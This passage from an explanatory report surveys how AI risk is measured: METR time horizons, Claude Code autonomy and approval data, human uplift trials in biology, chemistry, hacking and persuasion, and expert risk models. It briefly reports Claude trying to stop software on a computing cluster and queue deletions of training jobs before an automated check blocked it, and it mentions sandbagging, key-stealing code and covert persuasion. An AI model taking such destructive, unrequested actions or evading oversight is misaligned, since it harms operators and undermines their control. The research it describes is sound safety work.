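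The problem is mostly a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. In a later review of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that excluding publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects the model was simply good at a handful of optimisation problems.

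The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of task length also aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lewis's objection to capability scores therefore applies here, even though hours, unlike index points, have a true zero.

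METR has had to look beyond the original tasks to assess newer models. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on work that software can check, but based this mainly on one machine-learning task and on information from Anthropic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, used much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse where the work required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

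### Why a longer task isn't a larger harm

Some very destructive actions take little time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a session in which Claude tried to stop the software running on roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster. It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips, but an automated check blocked it. A person could type such commands in minutes, whereas writing a compiler can take months without causing harm.

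Repeating a task can increase the harm done without changing the model's time horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A fraudster using a model with a one-hour horizon can run a one-hour scam a thousand times and do a thousand times the damage.

A longer horizon raises the probability of success in attacks that require many dependent steps, like the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The fitted curve shows how much this increases expected damage if the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage per success stay fixed. The figures below again use a slope of 1.

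| Time the attack takes a person | Success with a 4-hour horizon | Success with an 8-hour horizon | Rise in expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 89% | 11% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% | 67% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 11% | 89% |

Doubling the horizon adds little to the harm from short attacks, which the model could already carry out, and nearly doubles the harm from very long ones. With this slope, the harm never quite doubles, though a steeper curve would allow larger increases. In ptd's formula, danger doubles whenever the horizon does. At this slope, that requires other factors to increase the harm too, such as more attackers or richer victims. That may well happen, but no measurement of task length can show it.

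The horizon can also differ greatly between METR's tasks and ordinary work. All of METR's tasks are self-contained (METR, 2026), while most human projects that last for months need collaboration. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation rather than METR's measurements. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Failure at office work is still weak evidence of safety, because causing harm doesn't require meeting an employer's standard.

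### How much autonomy people allow

Anthropic can observe permissions and supervision directly in Claude Code, its coding agent. It found that Claude typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that the models' ability wasn't the limit. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of that period, at nearly five hours. That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because METR measures how long tasks take humans and Anthropic measured how long Claude ran.

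Experienced users supervise Claude differently from beginners. New users let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. They had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. A single autonomy level would hide that change, because these users gave the agent more freedom and also watched it more actively.

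Anthropic also had Claude rate, from 1 to 10, the autonomy and the risk of 998,481 actions by agents built on its models. About 73 percent of the actions appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. The average scores for groups of similar actions show that autonomy and risk can be only loosely related.

| Group of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
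| Checking that a system is running | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Anthropic picked these groups because they were extreme, and it believes many of the thefts were security tests. The risk score is also a model's estimate of what could go wrong, so it doesn't measure harm that actually occurred.

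An August 2026 comparison by Anthropic comes closer to relating autonomy to the severity of outcomes. Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most requests for human approval with an automated check. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. The scale ran from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

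So in flagged sessions, the agents that asked people for permission less often did serious damage less often. But auto mode hands supervision to software, so this doesn't show that autonomy is safe. Users also chose their own mode, and may have kept manual approval for their most delicate work. And because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they don't show how common serious harm was overall. If Anthropic's systems had flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, serious harm would have been more common in auto mode across all sessions.

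An experiment supports the idea that manual approval often isn't supervision. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, while Claude Code's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been more careless than usual, but ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of requests. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that people tire of clicking "OK", but notes that auto mode let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through.

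### Autonomy on the five tests

METR can measure a model's time horizon before release, though this takes at least one to two weeks and works only up to the length of METR's longest tasks. A regulator can also inspect an agent's permissions in advance, one installation at a time. The regulator can't assess supervision beforehand, because nobody knows how carefully people will read the agent's requests until they start using the product.

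Agents that are better able to work unaided probably cause more harm, because attackers can delegate more to them and their own mistakes have longer to accumulate. The direction of the effect is less certain for permissions and supervision. Removing a safeguard that works will increase harm, but judging by Anthropic's figures, replacing an inattentive person with a decent automated check could reduce it.

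There is very little evidence about the shape or error of the relation between these measures and harm. Autonomy levels are ranks, so no curve can be fitted to them. Time horizons are amounts, but at the frontier they are already uncertain by a factor of two or more, before anyone tries to convert hours into losses. The auto mode comparison includes severity, but it compares two ways of approving actions in one product, so it can't be used to fit a curve.

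Settings matter even more here than for benchmark scores, because two of the three things called autonomy are part of the setting. The same model at the same autonomy level might run both an agent that can only read a calendar and one that can empty a bank account.

Some of these measures are easy to game. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's early suite had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them cybersecurity contests, so a developer could have lengthened its model's horizon by training on such contests. METR has since enlarged the suite. Shortening a horizon to escape a rule would be harder, for the same reason that lowering a score on a broad capability index would be. Human approval is the easiest requirement to satisfy on paper. Anthropic advises governments not to require it for every action. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions,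 but its testers' results support the advice.

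## Controlled experiments on how much AI helps an attacker

Training compute, benchmark scores and time horizons describe a model, but many of the attacks regulators fear also need a person to carry them out. A model could explain a laboratory procedure perfectly and still be of little use to someone who keeps contaminating the samples. Researchers can test this by giving an AI model to some people but not others and counting how many in each group complete a task. They call the difference uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to complete the task with the AI than with other available tools.

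### How an uplift study works

The design of these experiments comes from medical trials. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI, because those who would choose AI might also be more skilled. The group without AI has ordinary internet access, since an attacker without AI would still have a search engine. Both groups attempt a harmless task that requires much the same skills as the dangerous one, and the graders don't know who had AI.

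The researchers also register the main outcome before they see the results, so they can't measure many things and report whichever came out best. If AI made no difference and a team ran five independent comparisons, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the team would have a 23 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" effect.

Researchers report uplift in two ways that are easy to confuse. If p₀ is the success rate with the internet alone and p₁ is the rate with AI, then

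risk ratio = p₁ / p₀

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

The risk ratio and the odds ratio are nearly equal when success is rare. But if AI raises the success rate from 50 to 75 percent, the risk ratio is 1.5 and the odds ratio is 3.

In the equation that multiplies actors, attempts, probability of success and damage, the risk ratio is the factor by which AI changes the probability of success. Benchmarks indicate it only indirectly at best, but uplift trials are slow and expensive, so companies use them sparingly. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, the large AI developers' industry body, describes cheaper tests that can clear weaker models. A company can compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model it already considers safe, or check whether the new model removes a specific obstacle to an attack. If neither test is conclusive,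 the company can simulate a large part of the attack with and without AI.

### Trials on paper

Participants in early trials produced only written work. In January 2024 OpenAI published a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, in which half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. The same month, the research organisation RAND published a study in which 12 teams of three planned a fictional biological attack, some with a language model and some without. Expert graders found no significant difference between the plans, though the models often refused to help.

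Larger effects appeared in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Participants with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent of the marks and the internet group averaged 25 percent, a ratio of about 2.5. That ratio compares marks rather than chances of success, and a plan that scores 63 percent may still be certain to fail.

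The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the ten with the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than six people with only the internet. The newer model improved scores, but nobody in any group produced a protocol without a critical failure. Because every group's success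 rate was zero, no risk ratio can be calculated.

Comparison groups became smaller or disappeared as the models improved. In Anthropic's June 2026 chemistry trial for Claude Mythos 5, seven chemists used the model and three used only the internet. The company reported significant uplift, but with a comparison group that small, one unusually able chemist could have changed the result. In the biology exercise for the same model, five teams of three wrote attack scenarios, and every plan had at least one critical gap. Anthropic mentions no teams working without the model, so the exercise can't show how much the model contributed.

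### The same generation of models in a laboratory

Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest uplift trial so far in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked there over 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received goals but no instructions, and they couldn't ask anyone for technical help. The five tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the product was a virus not known to cause disease.

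The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which four people managed with AI and five without it. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters, multiplying them by 2.6, or having any effect in between.

Other results suggested that AI helped. In cell culture (keeping living cells growing), 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they combined all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. The interval ran from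 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect. This is probably the best single estimate of how much AI helped with laboratory work in mid-2025.

On written and coding tasks, models of the same generation helped much more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with science or engineering backgrounds each worked under one condition. AI raised average accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The study's headline figure of 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio; the risk ratio is about 3.4. Four of the tests had scores from experts who used only the internet, and novices with AI beat those experts on three.

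The table shows some of these results alongside those of Hong and colleagues. The figures for written tasks are average scores, and those for laboratory tasks are the share of people who succeeded.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (written) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (written) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Long-form virology, key paper supplied (written) | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |
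| Cell culture (laboratory) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| All three core tasks (laboratory) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Part of the contrast comes from the different starting rates. When 55 percent of people succeed without AI, the ratio can't exceed about 1.8 even if everyone with AI succeeds, whereas a score of 5 percent could rise twentyfold. That doesn't explain the result for the three core tasks, where the success rate had plenty of room to rise.

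### What the gap means for test scores

OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to one of the laboratory trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026). A regulator who judged o3 by that test would have expected it to turn many of the trial's novices into competent laboratory workers. The novices had o3 and other models, but they completed the core tasks no more often than people with a search engine.

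Hong and colleagues suggest that the tests measure how much AI helps experts rather than novices. Experts write the questions in technical language, and they can spot a bad answer or ask a better follow-up question, which novices often can't. Some laboratory skills are also hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, plausibly because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

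The long-form virology result suggests that much of the benefit on paper comes from finding information. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the most important published paper for that task, and the advantage of having AI disappeared. (They also left out part of the instructions by accident, and some models refused to help, so this is weak evidence.)

A model's high test scores are therefore poor evidence that it helps novices do more in a laboratory. The inability argument relies on low scores, which are better evidence that the model doesn't help, provided it wasn't sandbagging.

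### Whether the laboratory trial understates the help

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and some of the failures were due to the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They examined a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who reached this step as having passed, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could work.

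Twelve of the 60 eventually succeeded at the task. The success rate at the bench was 21 percent among the original 56 and 41 percent among the 29 with a workable plan. Lack of laboratory skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than it first appeared, and bad advice was a larger one. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. Nobody knows whether the people with bad plans would have done as well as the 29 if they had received good ones.

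Other SecureBio scientists doubt that inexperience offers much protection. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest kinds of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The cell culture results partly fit this, since more than half of the novices without AI managed a task the organisers had expected to be hard.

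The trial was also too small. Its organisers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and the real rates were far lower. With so few successes, they calculate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, is

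n ≈ 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

To detect a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site had. If only one novice in a thousand could do the task without AI, detecting a doubling would take about 23,500 people in each group. Trials of this kind are therefore least practical for the hardest tasks, the ones that currently keep most people from causing a catastrophe.

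Participants may have used the models badly. They had four hours of training, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what went wrong with an experiment. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier users did better at cell culture. A determined attacker might learn to use the models well, or recruit someone who already does.

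Anthropic tested that kind of recruitment in June 2026 by pairing six biologists with people skilled at using language models. The teams had a defensive task, which was to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. So AI may close much of the gap between a trained biologist and a specialist, even if it did little for novices a year earlier.

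Neither exercise included teams without AI. For the June exercise, graders' estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI averaged 72.5 working days. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes similar figures from Anthropic's November exercise, in which 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Such judgements are a poor substitute for a comparison group. During Active Site's trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's conclusions about Mythos 5.1, urged the company to scale up its human-run tests and work with outside groups on new ones.

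### Trials of hacking and persuasion

For the 2024 paper that introduced Llama 3, Meta asked 62 employees, half of them security experts, to attack one practice target with only the internet and a different one with the help of its 405-billion-parameter model. The model made no significant difference, even though everyone had already had some practice before using it. That result is weak evidence about current models, some of which can complete the simulated corporate-network attack unaided. Once an agent can do the whole job, its user's skill matters much less, and the model's success rate alone becomes a reasonable estimate of what a novice could achieve with it.

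Persuasion experiments can measure the real outcome rather than a proxy, because nobody has to build anything dangerous. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But the effect depends heavily on how people encounter the AI. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) studied 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A chatbot that covertly worked its arguments into other conversations for eight weeks shifted opinion on an economic policy by about 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21. An estimate of the covert campaign's effect based only on the open conversation would have been about twenty times too high.

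### Why an uplift ratio is not a damage estimate

Suppose that AI really does multiply a novice's chance of success by 1.42. If N people attempt an attack each year and each success does damage D, the extra expected damage is

N × (p₁ − p₀) × D

With ten attempts a year and a 5 percent chance of success without AI, the model adds about one successful attack every five years. If the chance without AI is one in 10,000, the model adds one every 2,400 years at the same uplift ratio. Estimating damage from an uplift ratio therefore requires a baseline success rate, and nobody has a reliable one for biological attacks.

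The number of attempts is just as uncertain. Active Site paid its participants to try, so the trial can't show how many people would try on their own. AI might increase that number by making the work look easier. If it raised the number of attempts in the first example from ten a year to 100, there would be 6.6 extra successes a year instead of 0.21. An experiment with a fixed number of participants would not measure almost all of that increase.

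An uplift trial also removes most of the defences. Active Site provided an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, whereas an attacker would have to obtain both without attracting attention. Participants also did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. The trial did not measure the size of D, because participants passed by producing a sample of sufficient quality, which does not show how many people a weapon would injure. Anthropic says that the factors linking measured uplift to actual risk "remain difficult to quantify".

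Modest effects on each task could still produce a large effect on a whole attack. If an attack required five independent steps and AI multiplied the chance of passing each by 1.42, it would multiply the chance of completing all five by 5.8. With the ends of the trial's interval in place of 1.42, the overall factor could be anywhere from 0.2 to 123. Real steps aren't independent, since someone good at one is probably good at the next. Hong and colleagues' model gives a ratio of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together.

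The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to convert uplift into risk by asking people to estimate the risk. Its paper *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of Active Site's trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold uplift would double the risk if, for example, novices accounted for a quarter of the original risk and AI multiplied only their share by five. But forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks in the original trial, and only 5 percent did.

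## Risk models that turn capability scores into expected damage

A risk model breaks a harmful event into steps, gives each step a number and combines the numbers into an expected loss. If some of those numbers depend on an AI model's test scores, the risk model converts scores into expected damage. This is the closest anyone has come to building a yield-to-damage function for AI. But most of the numbers are expert opinions. Researchers collect and combine experts' numerical estimates through a structured procedure called expert elicitation because they have measurements for few of the quantities involved.

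### One step of one attack

In an early pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) imagined a criminal gang that sends carefully targeted phishing emails to an S&P 500 company, installs malware on its systems and then steals data or money. The pilot covered only one step of this attack, creating and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters had put the gang's chance of succeeding at that step without AI at 25 percent.

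To measure capability, the researchers used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, which gives a rough ranking by difficulty. They chose five puzzles and, for each, asked how likely the gang would be to succeed with its malware if it had full access to a language model that could reliably solve that puzzle but none harder.

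The experts followed a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). For each puzzle, they spent seven and a half minutes reading a description and making a first estimate. They then saw each other's estimates, discussed them for five minutes, and took two and a half minutes to give a final estimate. The researchers averaged the final estimates. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to force agreement. It seems to have cleared up at least one misunderstanding, since one expert's estimate for the easiest puzzle fell from 75 percent to 30 percent.

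The researchers invited twenty experts. Nine took part, in two groups, and seven answered every question. The researchers then excluded two who had misread the question, which left five sets of answers for the three harder puzzles.

| Puzzle | Fastest human team | Final estimates, group A | Final estimates, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
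| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

From these answers, Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of early 2025 raised the gang's chance from 25 percent to 30–35 percent, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65 percent.

The five experts' estimates for the hardest puzzle average 58 percent, but none of them gave that figure. Their answers fall into two groups more than 30 points apart and differ by at most five points within each group, so the sample looks more like two opinions than five. Group A thought that many gangs have limited technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that could solve such hard puzzles. Group B thought that real malware work involves many connected problems rather than one isolated puzzle,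 and that few criminals know how to get the best out of a model.

Murray and colleagues think finding this disagreement was useful. They think tests closer to real attacks, such as uplift trials, would settle it, but more puzzles would not. Later evidence partly favours group A, because a model released in 2026 could solve a long series of connected problems to complete the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

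### From a probability to a loss

In the four-factor equation for expected harm, the malware stage is part of the probability of success. If AI affects only that stage, expected loss is multiplied by the new probability divided by the old one. This factor is 1.2 to 1.4 (30/25 to 35/25) for the models of early 2025, and 1.6 to 2.6 (40/25 to 65/25) for a model that solves the whole benchmark.

The table compares these figures with the effect of changing the number of gangs. The loss without AI and with the original number of gangs is 1.

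| AI available to the gangs | A tenth as many gangs | Same number of gangs | Ten times as many gangs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Models of early 2025 | 0.12–0.14 | 1.2–1.4 | 12–14 |
| Model that solves all of Cybench | 0.16–0.26 | 1.6–2.6 | 16–26 |

A tenfold change in the number of gangs affects the expected loss more than any disagreement about what Cybench scores mean. Even a model that guaranteed working malware could only raise the probability of working malware from 25 to 100 percent, which would quadruple the loss, while the number of gangs has no such limit.

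If a regulator miscounts the gangs, the error cancels out of any comparison between losses with and without the model. It doesn't cancel if the regulator wants a figure in dollars, or if AI changes how many gangs there are. Experts in a later SaferAI study disagreed about whether AI would change the number. Some argued that the main barrier to joining the ransomware business isn't technical, since the LockBit group asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old, freely available code, especially in countries where the law is weak.

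### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, the organisation behind the pilot, has since extended the approach to whole attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes six steps.

1. The researchers choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. Their categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, which they cut to a manageable number by looking for attacks that are plausible, common in the past and likely to benefit from AI.
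2. They break each scenario into the same four factors, and divide the probability of success into stages.
3. They estimate each of these for a world without AI, using past incidents and other statistics, and a specialist reviews the result.
4. They choose a key risk indicator for each quantity, meaning a measurable sign of what an AI model can do. They use benchmarks because these are cheap and work for many models, whereas an uplift trial covers one generation of models and soon goes out of date.
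5. Experts estimate how each quantity would change if an AI model could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. A computer combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing values at random many times over.

To test the specialist review in the third step, the researchers secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which suggests that the review can catch gross errors, though the researchers ran the test only once, with one reviewer.

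For each quantity in the simulation, every expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. The computer turns these answers into a probability curve. It then picks an expert at random, draws one value from each of that expert's curves, and multiplies the values to get an expected loss. After many repetitions, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are.

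Multiplying the best guesses would be simpler but would usually give too low an answer. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the researchers use a curve whose average is

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. If a gang most likely makes two attacks a year but might make anything from one to fifteen, the average is (1 + 8 + 15) / 6 = 4, twice the best guess. If the number of gangs and the damage per success are lopsided to the same degree, and the three are independent, the expected loss is eight times what the best guesses imply.

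A single ransomware scenario required 50 best guesses from each expert, each with a range and reasons, and SaferAI estimates that this takes up to a month of part-time work. The researchers therefore also tried having a language model make the estimates. They had Anthropic's Claude play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, and told it to analyse each benchmark task, make an estimate, check for over- or underconfidence and consider whether the implications were realistic.

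### Nine kinds of cyberattack

In the cybersecurity paper that supplied the four-factor equation for expected harm, Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios. These range from an amateur redirecting a company's invoice payments to a government stealing missile designs. Claude made estimates for all of them, and nine human experts did so for one, in which a gang of about ten people attacks small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, hoping for around $100,000 from each.

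Each risk model outputs an expected annual loss in dollars. But the researchers present the effect of AI mainly as a multiple of the expected loss without AI, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the estimates are better suited to comparing risks and choosing priorities.

With the AI models available in October 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in the invoice fraud. It rose further with a hypothetical model that solved both benchmarks in the study, Cybench and BountyBench (a set of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find). AI capabilities have advanced a good deal since then, so the hypothetical model may now better represent the models available. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source of change. Claude's reasons for this included the risk of attracting the police and a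 shortage of the infrastructure that attacks need.

Human experts and Claude gave similar probabilities for the ransomware scenario, within 6 percent of each other on average. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, for which Claude's estimates were often lower, by up to 70 percent. As a result, the human experts' estimate of the rise in total loss was in some cases more than ten times as large as Claude's. In the simulations based on the human estimates, a small number of extreme results also pulled the average loss above at least three-quarters of the results.

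In tests with the pilot's malware question, Claude's estimates and reasoning closely matched those of group B, one of the two groups of experts. Murray and colleagues report that Claude tends to be more doubtful than people about the value of solving competition puzzles, which was also group B's position. Using Claude to save time therefore means taking group B's side in an unsettled argument.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, Claude's estimates implied that AI had reduced the expected loss. Claude reasoned in part that the AI tools of the time would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them, which is possible. But the researchers also found an arithmetical cause. Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges for attacks with AI than the ranges it had received for attacks without AI. In the earlier example, narrowing the range from 1–15 to 1–3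 attacks a year while keeping the best guess at two cuts the average from four to two, which halves the expected loss.

Converting a benchmark score into the form that the risk models need also loses information. The experts' estimates assume that an AI model can solve every task up to some level of difficulty and none above it, but real models fail some easy tasks and solve some harder ones. The best result on BountyBench came from an OpenAI agent that solved the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st easiest of the 47 tasks. Those ranks add up to 113. The researchers treated the agent as able to solve tasks 1 to 14, because the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and adding 15 would exceed 113. They therefore credited it with twelve tasks it had failed and ignored the three hardest tasks it had solved. Attackers need only one flaw that works, so those three may matter more than the twelve it failed.

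### From a laboratory result to deaths

The best-known biological estimate starts from a trial result instead of a benchmark score. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers an individual or very small group that engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. He asks what would follow if a randomised trial showed that AI enabled another 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if a panel of experts judged AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory.

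His risk model has six quantities: how many people have each level of training, what share of them could make the virus, how likely the authorities are to stop them, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill. He estimated these from past cases, comparable events in other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts) then reviewed his work and gave their own estimates. The ranges in brackets are 90 percent intervals.

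| Estimate | Without such AI | With such AI and no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

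Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. If AI also helped people discover new viruses capable of causing epidemics, his estimate would rise to 50,000 deaths a year.

In his model, the number of people able to carry out such an attack grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk of an epidemic grows only about sevenfold. This is mainly because he assumes the people who gain the ability are less likely to attempt an attack. Without AI, he puts the share who would try in a given year at 0.3 per million for biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience, and at 0.03 per million for science graduates. AI doubles the graduates' figure to 0.06. No trial can measure these shares, and the expected deaths are proportional to them.

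The top of Righetti's range for expected deaths with AI is about 250 times the bottom, while estimates of the death toll at Hiroshima differ by a factor of two. Most of the uncertain quantities are the same with and without AI, so the heavy overlap between the two ranges doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. For example, an epidemic that would kill ten times as many people as he expects would do so whether or not AI helped to start it. His sevenfold ratio between the two death tolls is therefore more reliable than either toll, but a yield-to-damage function needs the tolls themselves.

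The reviewers' figures are close to Righetti's, which is mildly encouraging, but they gave them while reviewing his report, and people who have just seen a number tend to give similar estimates. Righetti has also worked with John Halstead on a risk assessment for AI-enabled computer worms, which Murray and colleagues group with the biological estimates.

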